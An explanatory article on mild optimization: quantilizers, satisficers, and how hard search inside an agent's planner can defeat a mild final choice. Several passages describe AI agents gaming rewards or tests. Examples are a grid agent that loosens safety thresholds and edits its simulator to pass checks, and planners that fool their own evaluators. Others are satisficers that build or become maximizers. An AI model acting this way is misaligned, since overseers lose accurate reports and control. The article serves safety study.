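# Mild optimization inside an agent: limiting its reasoning and search as well as its actions

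## What is mild optimization, and where in an agent does optimization happen?

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal only as hard as a good enough result requires. AI designers usually write down a measure of success and have the machine look for whatever scores highest on it. The written measure nearly always leaves something out, and a machine that searches hard enough tends to find the cases where the omission matters. This problem led researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, to become interested in mildness. A mild agent is supposed to stop before it finds those cases. Whether it would stop in time depends partly on what happens inside the agent before it acts, since it can search for plans without limit and be mild only when choosing among them.

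*Mild optimization*, a wiki page of the alignment community, gives the example of a powerful AI agent asked to paint one car pink. A mild agent paints one car pink and stops. An agent without mildness might fill galaxies with pink cars, even if its goal is worth 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra cars add no value under this goal once one is pink, but the agent can never be quite sure that it has succeeded, because the paint may be peeling or the camera may be faulty. A 0.9999 chance of a pink car has a higher expected value than a 0.999 chance, so the agent has a reason to convert more matter into pink cars if doing so raises the probability even slightly. A limited goal therefore does not guarantee limited effort. An order to keep side effects low does not guarantee it either, because an agent can pursue that order to extremes too.

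### Three ways to choose from one list

Suppose the agent has five options. Each option's score is the agent's estimate of the probability that at least one car ends up pink, and its base probability is how often a person with the same job would choose it. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Base probability | Score | Maximizer | Satisficer (threshold 0.95) | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
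| Put the job off | 0.300 | 0.05 | never | rejects | never |
| Paint the car with a brush | 0.400 | 0.90 | never | rejects | never |
| Spray the car in a garage | 0.250 | 0.97 | never | accepts | 50% |
| Spray it, check it, add a second coat | 0.049 | 0.99 | never | accepts | 49% |
| Take over every paint factory and paint every car | 0.001 | 0.9999 | always | accepts | 1% |

An expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest probability-weighted score, here the paint factories. A satisficer accepts any option whose score passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, three options pass, including the factories, and which one the satisficer takes depends on the order in which it considers them.

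A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, picks at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution. With q = 0.1, it counts down from the top score until the base probabilities add up to 0.1. This includes all of the factory and second-coat rows (0.001 and 0.049) and a fifth of the garage row (0.05). Dividing each share by 0.1 gives the percentages in the last column. In general, a quantilizer picks no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). The factory plan's probability rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the most this limit allows. At q = 1 the quantilizer copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer.

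The base distribution is the probability distribution over options that a mild optimizer starts from, usually one that its designers think is safe. The second column of the table is an example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the alignment research group where Taylor worked. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the design, suggested that the base could weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The resulting agent would be a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

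### Why anyone would want a weaker optimizer

The case for mild optimization rests on goals that are roughly right but wrong somewhere. With a perfect goal, there would be no reason to hold back. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a system chooses among three outputs with base probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and worst output scores highest. Drawing from the base distribution gives an average quality of 0.743, while maximizing the score gives 0.4. A quantilizer with q = 0.5, applied to the same numbers, would choose the best output 96% of the time and average 0.88. Mild optimization gets most of the benefit of the score's information about quality here, while rarely choosing the output that the score overrates.

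Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, describes how aggressively optimizing a proxy, a stand-in for the real goal, tends to lead outside the region where the proxy is useful. For example, when a language model drafts N answers and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest, a larger N makes it more likely that the scorer has misjudged the answer it keeps. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), true quality therefore does not rise steadily with N.

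An agent's scores can be wrong about only one state and still lead it to a terrible outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0, and the last is a crash. The agent's scores match the first three ratings but give the crash 1.0, so enough optimization of those scores produces the crash. They prove that a fatal mistake about a single state exists in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, but they say explicitly that the theorem leaves open how often training would produce one.

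Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that runs an energy grid and has to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a single change accepted. Under the paper's assumptions, which include that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, the danger comes from the agent's competence. The paper also proves "Goldilocks' Law", which states that some flawed goal, pursued with suitably limited optimization pressure, beats the best policy that uses no information. This is encouraging, but the theorem only shows that a suitable pressure exists.

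Pursuing a goal mildly helps an agent only if the goal is approximately right near ordinary behaviour. In an exact toy model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true reward starts at 0.3085, rises to about 0.666 as the system optimizes a proxy harder, and falls to 0.398 as optimization pressure increases further. With a second, worse proxy, true reward declines from the start.

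Carey's experiments, which used three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards, mostly fit this picture. The maximizers gamed the reward in all three tasks. In one, a hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward did so and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every task, but imitating the human demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the three.

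### The problem as posed in 2016

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists mild optimization among eight open problems. In its examples, a system told to make paperclips makes as many as physics allows. Another, told to make only 1,000, uses every resource it can reach to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors are not faulty. A third, penalized for side effects, puts the same energy into keeping bystanders from noticing it. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that reaches its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, by plans that are "clever enough but not 'maximally clever'".

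They pointed out that many systems of the time were already mild because they lacked resources and ability, and that this protection would fade. They also noted that makeshift forms of mildness were already in use. Engineers stop training early so that a model does not fit its data too closely, and game designers limit how far ahead a computer opponent searches so that people can enjoy playing against it. They found satisficing inadequate because if a clever system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as possible, and that plan meets the requirement. They thought quantilizers were more promising but saw a difficulty in finding a base distribution where an ordinary draw is safe and a draw from the top 1% is good enough to do the job.

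A more basic obstacle was that it was "not yet clear how to measure optimization", and without a measure, a designer cannot penalize a system for optimizing too hard. Taylor and colleagues suggested penalizing displays of high intelligence. They also suggested testing systems in games with exploitable glitches, where a well-behaved player would score highly without using the glitches.

### Measuring how hard something has selected

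Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) had already proposed one candidate measure. It ranks all outcomes by preference and takes the probability that a random draw does at least as well as the outcome achieved. The base-two logarithm of that probability's reciprocal is the number of bits of selection, so choosing the best 1 in 2ⁿ is n bits. In the car table, a draw from the base distribution matches the factory plan one time in 1,000, so the maximizer exerts about 10 bits. The second-coat plan or better comes up one time in 20, which is about 4.3 bits. Gaining the last hundredth of a point in score therefore takes more than five extra bits.

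KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For an agent that picks option x with probability P(x), where the base probability is B(x), the divergence is the sum over all options of P(x) · log₂(P(x)/B(x)). The 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the base probability by 10 for options that make up half of its choices and by 2 for the other half, so its divergence is 0.5 × 3.32 + 0.5 × 1, or about 2.16 bits (1.50 nats, the same quantity with natural logarithms). The maximizer's divergence is again about 10 bits. The formula doesn't include the options' scores, so an agent that always put off painting the car would still have a divergence of 1.74 bits.

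KL divergence has become the working measure of how far optimization has moved a language model from its starting point during training. Practitioners loosely call this "KL distance," according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Marklund and colleagues also use KL divergence to define a limited agent, which maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a harmless starting distribution, where λ is the optimization pressure.

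Neither number resolves the issue that Taylor and colleagues raised. Bits of selection don't measure how much better one outcome is than the next, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews attempts to include the size of these differences. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring can make one variant arbitrarily low. Another variant doubles when all utilities are doubled, even though their scale is arbitrary. The review leaves the search for a satisfactory measure open.

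The measure's second gap matters more for what goes on inside an agent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. An agent that examines ten million plans and then sprays the car in a garage gets the same score as an agent whose first idea was the garage.

More recent work measures goal-directedness, but has a similar limitation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) formally defines it for decision problems and gives algorithms for computing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what full use of its abilities would achieve, where 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A mild agent with unused ability should score somewhere in between, but so should an agent that reasoned as hard as it could and then held back, so the score doesn't distinguish them. *Goal-Directedness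 is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any such figure reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. That doesn't seem like enough reason to give up on limiting optimization, since an engineer who limits search depth or thinking time only needs to count steps, whether or not goal-directedness can be measured objectively.

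### Four places where an agent can optimize

The car table was already filled in. In a real agent, the rows are candidate plans, and a component called the planner has to produce them. A planner can list a few obvious ideas, or it can search through millions of plans and pass on only those likely to score well. If it does such a search, much of the selection happens before the agent draws a plan from the list.

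The evaluator, the part of the agent that scores candidate plans, needs beliefs about how paint dries and how factory owners respond to a takeover. Forming beliefs also involves selection, because the agent keeps the explanations that best fit its evidence and may look for more evidence.

Third, the agent decided how long to make the table. It stopped at five options, and before that it spent time on some questions and not others. It could have compared brands of paint for a minute or studied factory security for a year. Choosing what to think about is a decision with its own tradeoffs, and an agent can optimize it as hard as any other decision.

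Last comes the choice of a row. Everything before it is internal optimization: search or selection that happens inside the agent before it acts.

Most proposals for mild optimization limit only the last step, the choice among options. The satisficer's threshold and the quantilizer's random draw operate on options that already have scores, and neither limits how hard the agent works to find or score them. The central difficulty is whether a mild final choice protects anyone when the other three processes run at full strength. The *Mild optimization* page warns that a maximizing step can slip into almost any part of an agent's thinking.

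A few proposals limit the reasoning and search inside the agent. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a list of design principles from a work of role-playing fiction, forbids every part of the system to look for the best solution in any domain it has learned about, caps its thinking time, and restricts it to questions that its task requires. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes a penalty on computation that starts small and rises steeply as the agent reasons more. The game designers' limit on search depth is another example.

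Such limits have to meet a standard that Taylor and colleagues set for all eight of their problems, which is that a satisfactory long-term solution can't depend on the system's inability to come up with a particular strategy. A search that is merely too shallow to find the factory plan fails this standard because a more capable successor would find the plan.

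## Is a mild choice still mild if the search behind it was not?

A mild final choice keeps an agent close to its list of options, but this may offer no protection if a hard search produced the list. The search may have filled it with extreme plans, or with plans that the agent's evaluator has misjudged. It may also have found a plan to hand the whole job to a stronger optimizer.

### A random pick from a strongly selected list

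Suppose a planner writes 1,000,000 drafts, an evaluator scores them, and the planner passes the ten best to the agent, which picks one at random. The random pick adds no selection, so the KL divergence between the agent's choice and a random draw from the list is zero. But the ten plans are already the top 1 in 100,000, so any plan the agent picks has been through about 16.6 bits of selection.

In the car example, this agent would take over the paint factories. The takeover has a base probability of 0.001, so a million drafts from the base distribution contain about a thousand versions of it. These score higher than all the other drafts, so all ten plans on the shortlist are takeovers. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 applied to all million drafts would choose a takeover about 1% of the time. A quantilizer's formal guarantee is relative to its base distribution, so here it limits the chance of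 a takeover only if that base is the drafts rather than the shortlist.

The bits from successive stages add up. If the agent took the best plan from the shortlist of ten instead of a random one, it would add log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, for a total of 19.9, the same as choosing the best of a million. Making the last step random removes 3.3 of those 19.9 bits. If the planner instead supplied ten random drafts and the agent picked the best, the total would be only 3.3 bits. An agent that maximizes over ten ordinary drafts is therefore much milder than one that picks at random from ten carefully chosen ones.

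A planner can also select in stages. If it discards the worse half of its drafts seventeen times, it keeps the best 1 in 131,072. A planner that has learned which kinds of plan score well may never write down the poor ones, so an engineer would have no rejected drafts to count. Comparing only two or three plans, as people usually do, does not by itself make an agent safe, because those plans are not random and their safety depends on how the agent came up with them.

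A large number of bits is not dangerous in itself, however. Suppose the planner kept the ten shortest drafts, and a draft's length was unrelated to its content. The selection would again be 16.6 bits, but a takeover would be no more common on the shortlist than among all the drafts. Preselection defeats a mild choice only when the planner's criterion favours harmful plans. Here it does, because the planner ranks plans by the same score whose flaws were the reason for choosing mildly.

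### Scores that the search has inflated

Hard search also makes the scores less trustworthy. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of their estimates is biased. Choosing this way favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are good. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average.

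The overstatement grows with the number of options. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues) gives a formula for the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The third column of the table below applies this formula to plans that are all equally good. The last column covers a different error, a rare plan that fools the evaluator completely, and assumes that one random draft in 100,000 is such a plan.

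| Drafts searched | Bits of selection in taking the best | Average overstatement of the top score | Chance that the drafts include a plan that fools the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 99.995% |

A mild final choice does little to reduce the overstatement. Picking at random from the ten highest scores out of a million, instead of taking the very highest, lowers the average overstatement only from about 4.9 to about 4.5. Satisficing can fail in the same way. If all plans are worth zero and the threshold is 4, a satisficer searches about 32,000 plans on average to find one that passes, and its evaluator has overrated that plan by at least 4.

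Equally good plans are an extreme case, because only error can separate their scores. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Suppose that true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring plan out of ten then has an average true value of about 1.1. The best-scoring plan out of a million has an average score of about 6.9 and an average true value of about 3.4. The agent expects twice as much as it gets, but it still gets a much better plan by searching harder, so strong search with errors of this sort is disappointing rather than dangerous.

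In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the decision maker starts with an expectation of how good such options usually are and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. This removes the disappointment. But if all the errors are about the same size, the scores all shrink alike and stay in the same order, so the same plan still comes top. The remedy also requires the decision maker to know roughly how wrong the estimates can be, and an evaluator's worst mistakes tend to be ones that nobody anticipated.

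Those mistakes are the real danger for a mild agent. Suppose that each of the rare plans in the last column of the table outscores every honest plan. A search through a thousand drafts finds one of these rare plans only about 1% of the time. A million drafts contain about ten on average, and an agent that picks at random from the ten best drafts will choose one of them about 87% of the time. If it picked at random from all the drafts instead, the risk would be 1 in 100,000.

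The 87% assumes that the planner writes its drafts at random. A planner that has learned what raises the score could find such plans much faster. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) discusses when a main AI system is likely to exploit a helper system that judges or guides it. Exploitation is more likely if the main system has an incentive for it, for example because the helper's output is its training signal, and less likely if its goal has little to do with that output. The main system's ability and computing power also matter. Inside a single agent, the planner's task is usually to produce plans that the evaluator will score highly, so the incentive is there from the start.

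### Would a sensible agent try to fool its own evaluator?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this pressure on the evaluator comes from a bad design and that a sensible agent would avoid it. In his example, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about producing plans that she would rate as hard-working. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. Then the boy who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might discover a meaningless string of symbols that makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a string, because writing it down would not count as hard work.

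Turner called the faulty design "grader optimization", meaning that the planner mainly aims for a high output from the evaluator. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train an evaluator that was secure against a planner of similar intelligence. Turner also considered mild selection a poor fix, and had much the same doubts about thresholds and base distributions that Taylor and colleagues had raised.

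Turner sketched an alternative: an agent that wants to make diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. It also chooses what to think about. It can foresee that imagining a superintelligence skilled at deceiving it would not lead to many diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to synthesize them instead. The agent may be searching very hard, but it doesn't want to find plans that only look good.

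Turner thought that such an agent could still make mistakes. Someone choosing between three research projects might pass over the best one because they were in a bad mood when they considered it, but a mistake of that size is survivable. A commenter proposed a worse case, in which the hard-working boy reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery would cure his distractions, and dies when a friend operates on him. Turner agreed that this could happen, and replied that the boy would have made a mistake without searching for one.

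Critics in the comment threads doubted the distinction. One pointed out that the diamond agent's program is also a loop that changes a plan until an evaluator's output goes up, and asked for a definition that would count it as sound and the other design as unsound. Turner offered several and admitted that none was satisfactory. Turner's more convincing answer was that a planner's ideas depend on how it learned to plan. Training that rewards high evaluations teaches a planner tricks that work on the evaluator, so studying how the evaluator works is a natural idea for it. A planner that learned by making diamonds is more likely to come up with ideas about diamonds.

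A more serious objection concerns how the agent gets its values. If the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for them, it may come to value pictures. It can then pursue pictures with its full strength without fooling itself. Another commenter observed that what the programmer would call an exploit is, to such an AI, a clever way of getting what it wants. On this view, the conflict between planner and evaluator becomes a conflict between the AI and the people who trained it.

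One defender of Turner's view answered that grader optimization requires developers to build an evaluator that the planner can't exploit and also to get the planner to care about that evaluator's output, while the alternative only requires them to get the agent to care about diamonds. The critic replied that both designs depend on people being able to judge plans accurately, because training would otherwise reward the wrong plans. They eventually agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, though the defender still preferred Turner's.

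Turner's argument gives good reason to expect that an agent which cares about the right thing will not deliberately attack its own evaluator. It is less reassuring about errors that nobody is looking for. An overstatement of 4.9 arises from the number of plans alone, whatever the planner's motives. And if the trainers got the agent's values wrong, an agent that cares about its values will protect the error. Turner's agent also considers only a modest number of plans close to its past experience, and this limit on the search helps in both cases.

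### Handing the job to a stronger optimizer

A mild agent can also end up with a maximizer's results by creating a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes a satisficer that values paperclips and has a target of nine. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, and feels no need to make more or to keep recounting them. If it can rewrite its own program, though, it has a very easy way to reach the target. For a utility U, Armstrong's argument rests on this inequality:

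E(U, if there is an agent maximizing U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so the satisficer can't do better on average. Armstrong makes an exception for worlds where other agents punish maximizers. Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would meet its target. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to the maximizer. If rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier.

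A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because that meets her target, so her expected total is ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for the ten, and her expected total would be ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9, which meets her target.

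Outside such cases the title overstates the result. The inequality shows only that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, not that it wants to become one. Several commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that the change would also pass the threshold, so the agent's rule gives it no reason not to change either. The outcome then depends on how the agent chooses between acceptable options, which, as one commenter noted, the definition of a satisficer leaves open. An agent that prefers the option requiring the least work might well build a maximizer, while one that prefers the most familiar option probably wouldn't.

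Attempts in the same thread to tighten the definition ran into problems. A satisficer that looks only at the expected number of paperclips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is ten. It would reject that gamble if it counted at most nine paperclips in any outcome, but an agent that maximizes a capped count is still a maximizer, with the usual reason to pursue ever smaller gains in certainty. Another idea was to require that the expected value never fall below the threshold in future. Armstrong answered that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that it could not receive bad news.

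An agent forbidden to change its own code can still build a separate maximizer to gather resources, and that machine may keep going after the satisficer is satisfied. The same problem underlies the warning in *Mild optimization* about stray maximizing steps in an agent's thinking, since taking the highest-ranked answer is often as easy as taking a random good one and a satisficer accepts either. Yudkowsky describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A property is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it when redesigning itself or building a successor. A satisficer would approve its own way of thinking, but it would also approve a maximizer's.

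Limiting an agent's effort is a poor safeguard here, because delegating takes little effort. Yudkowsky remarks that a sufficiently intelligent person who wanted to avoid hard work would at some point build an AI to do it. Similarly, an agent could stay within a limit on thinking time by thinking for ten seconds and starting a program that searches for a year. Yudkowsky therefore wants the optimization done by anything the agent creates to count as the agent's own. Building a second mild agent could still be acceptable.

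Quantilizers do better on this test. If people in the agent's position would launch a powerful maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100,000, however well the launch scores. But this bound holds only if the base distribution is ordinary behaviour. A million drafts of ordinary behaviour contain about one such launch, and a planner that passes the ten best to the quantilizer will probably include it.

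### When strong search does no harm

A car's route finder in effect compares every route on its map and returns the quickest. Nothing about this search is mild, but it is safe because its output can only be a list of roads, however hard it searches. The search can still exploit errors in the map. If the map shows a closed bridge as open, the bridge may look like a shortcut, and the route finder will then favour routes across it. The damage is small, because the driver arrives at a barrier and turns round.

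The same would be true of the car-painting agent if its planner could only choose from a garage's price list. Without the factory row, a maximizer would pick the spray job with the check and the second coat, and it wouldn't need to be milder. The rule that no part of a system may look for the best solution would forbid both this agent and the route finder, which seems stricter than these cases require.

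Turner accepted a version of this point. A correspondent suggested an evaluator that gives 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. Maximizing that score is harmless because the designer has already chosen the plan. Turner guessed that the trouble starts when an agent has to find a plan that its designers could not have specified. Turner also expected few problems with a small set of actions, but thought that three paragraphs of English already gave a clever agent enough room to find text that would mislead its evaluator.

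The number of options in a search matters less than how bad the worst one is. A chess program searches an enormous number of positions, but it can only return a legal move. A list of two options is dangerous if one of them is a program that nobody has examined. A wide search can also lead to a mild choice if the planner passes along everything it finds. In the pink car example, the harm came from keeping only the ten best drafts. When the quantilizer receives all million, the probability of the takeover stays at about 1%, the same as with the five-row table.

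The case against strong search is therefore right about an agent whose planner can propose almost anything and ranks some terrible plans highly before the mild step begins. Its opponents are right when a designer can vouch for every option the search might return, including options that score well only because of a mistake. A larger agent can use this kind of search as a tool, but the larger agent then decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers. Yudkowsky's exception for satisficers is correspondingly narrow. It covers only an agent whose every step of thought is a fixed, known algorithm that satisfices, and which sets up no further computation more complicated than a pocket calculator. This excludes any agent that writes and runs its own programs.

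## What happens to a quantilizer's guarantee when the agent's own planner proposes the options?

A quantilizer's designer doesn't have to vouch for every option, as a route finder's designer can, because a few terrible options do little damage if they are rare in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad apples. Taylor turned this intuition into a theorem that limits expected harm relative to the base distribution, but an agent whose planner writes its own options no longer draws from that base.

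### Why expected harm grows by at most 1/q

The proof takes two steps. Because a quantilizer drops all but the top fraction q of the base and divides what is left by q, the agent's probability P(x) for any option x with base probability B(x) satisfies

P(x) ≤ B(x)/q

Now let c(x) be the hidden cost of option x, meaning the harm it does that the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know these costs, but none of them may be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives

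Σ P(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(x) · c(x)

The left side is the agent's expected hidden harm, and the sum on the right is the same quantity for an ordinary draw from the base. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. In the car table, suppose that taking over the paint factories does 1,000 units of harm and the other options do none. The expected harm is then 1 for the base, 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer, which is exactly its limit, and 1,000 for the maximizer.

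Quantilizing also gets the highest average score of any rule that keeps the expected cost within 1/q times the base's, whatever the hidden costs are. An agent that gave some option x a probability above B(x)/q would exceed that limit if x did all the harm, so B(x)/q caps the probability of each option. A quantilizer maximizes the average score under these caps by giving the top-scoring option as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

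Carey points out that an agent can't get a quantilizer's guarantee by maximizing a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to human behaviour. Such an agent would settle on a single option. When options form a continuum, any single one has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on the hidden harm it could cause.

The guarantee also depends on hidden costs never being negative, but a score can leave out benefits as well as harms. Carey extends the theorem to cases where the hidden benefit of an option is at most b and the base has an average hidden loss of at most k. The guarantee becomes the average score minus k/q minus (1/q − 1) · b. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the deduction is 10 if there are no hidden benefits and 55 if b is 5. Ordinary actions may do great good and great harm that nearly cancel, and a quantilizer may keep the harm while losing the good. If neither the hidden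 benefits nor the hidden harms have a limit, only pure imitation of the base has any guarantee.

### Filtering the options first

Suppose a disastrous plan has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 under a trusted base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with probability at most 1 in 10,000, which a designer might accept.

Now suppose that the planner produces each option by drawing n plans from the base and passing only the best to the quantilizer. The disastrous plan can be passed on only if it is among the n drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. This filter therefore multiplies the plan's probability by up to n, and the quantilizer multiplies it again by up to 1/q.

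| Filter before the quantilizer | Chance of disaster after the filter, at most | Chance after quantilizing with q = 0.01, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Best of 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 (no limit) |

These limits are close to what would happen if the disastrous plan had the highest score of all. It would then beat every plan it was compared with and rank first in the quantilizer's ordering. For the best of 10,000, the exact probability is 0.995 instead of 1, which is no more useful.

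Making the last step milder can't restore the original guarantee. With q = 1 the quantilizer doesn't select at all, but after a best-of-1,000 filter, the probability of choosing a one-in-a-million plan is still limited only to at most 1 in 1,000. That limit is ten times worse than quantilizing the unfiltered base at q = 0.01. A one-in-a-million plan is 19.9 bits away from ordinary behaviour. A best-of-10,000 filter accounts for 13.3 of those bits, and the quantilizer at q = 0.01 accounts for the other 6.6.

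The factor of n holds for any method of choosing among the n drafts, even if the evaluator is completely wrong. An agent that draws ten plans from a trusted base and takes the one it likes best can make any plan at most ten times as likely as it was under the base. But picking at random from the ten best of a million drafts amounts to quantilizing with q = 0.00001, so a plan can become up to 100,000 times as likely.

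A quantilizer that works by sampling needs about 1/q drafts to find one in the top fraction q. If only one in a billion ordinary drafts is good enough, sampling is too slow, and the agent needs a planner that searches for good plans directly. The bound is weakest in these cases, because the planner has to make good plans far more common than they were in the base distribution, and it may do the same for bad plans that score well.

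### Many mild steps in a row

Most agents choose one step at a time, looking at each result before choosing the next, rather than choosing a complete plan at the start. If an agent quantilizes each of k steps, each step can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the base, so a particular sequence can be up to (1/q)^k times as likely. With q = 0.1, six steps are enough to raise a sequence's probability from one in a million to near certainty. Selection inside the planner compounds in a similar way. Suppose each of a plan's six parts has a base probability of 1 in 10, which makes the whole plan one in a million. A planner that drafts ten versions of each part and keeps the best-scoring one can raise the plan's probability to about 1 in 13 with only sixty drafts.

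Taylor illustrated the difference with two simple games. In each, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, with a uniform base distribution. With q = 0.125, quantilizing each game separately means picking two numbers at random between 0.875 and 1, for an average total of 1.875. These pairs make up 1/64 of all pairs, so each is 64 times as likely as before. Quantilizing the two games together means picking at random from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. The average total is then about 1.67, and no pair is more than 8 times as likely as before. Quantilizing separately therefore earns slightly more, but its worst-case risk is eight times as high.

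The compounding does no harm if hidden costs add up from step to step. The cost of each step, and therefore the total, is then at most 1/q times its usual amount. But Taylor also described a case where costs don't add up this way. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. With q = 0.5, no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin. Yet the million trades together could form the code of a hostile AI, which coin flips would almost never produce.

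A designer could keep the overall factor small by making each step milder. Staying within a factor of 100 over twenty steps limits each step to a factor of about 1.26, which means the agent chooses from the top 79% of options each time and does little more than imitate its base distribution.

Kosoy's quantilal control avoids some of this compounding. It applies to a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent's actions move the world between a finite number of states, and it assumes that any hidden penalty depends only on the state. For each state, it compares how often the agent visits it with how often a trusted reference policy does. The agent maximizes its expected reward minus a constant times the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. The limit covers the whole run, and an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For the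 trading program, however, a state would have to include the entire record of trades, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible records. People must also have reason to trust the reference policy.

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests another approach, in which the agent defines one quantilized distribution over complete plans, then draws the steps one at a time, each according to its probability given the steps already chosen. If the agent knows these conditional probabilities exactly, no complete plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A commenter doubted that such exact factorizations would often be available. Small errors could compound. If each step were 5% too likely, a 100-step plan could be about 130 times too likely.

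*Embedded Agency* raises the related worry that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep its quantilizing algorithm when it improves itself or builds a new agent. The bound already limits this risk when the agent chooses a complete plan once, but the guarantee is much weaker when the agent reaches a harmful successor through a hundred separately quantilized steps.

### A guarantee about the planner's own plans

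Taylor's proof doesn't require the base distribution to come from people. If the planner proposes plan x with probability G(x), a quantilizer that draws from G chooses x with probability at most G(x)/q. Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of a plan drawn directly from G. This bound holds for any planner, including one that searches as hard as it can.

Nobody has shown that a typical proposal from a capable planner is safe. If the planner proposes takeovers 5% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may choose a takeover half the time without violating the theorem. Testing could in principle show that a planner is safe enough, but showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one proposal in a million is disastrous would require about three million proposals with no disaster among them, as well as a reliable way to recognize a disaster. The planner would also have to remain unchanged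 after the test, which rules out one that keeps learning from its evaluator's scores.

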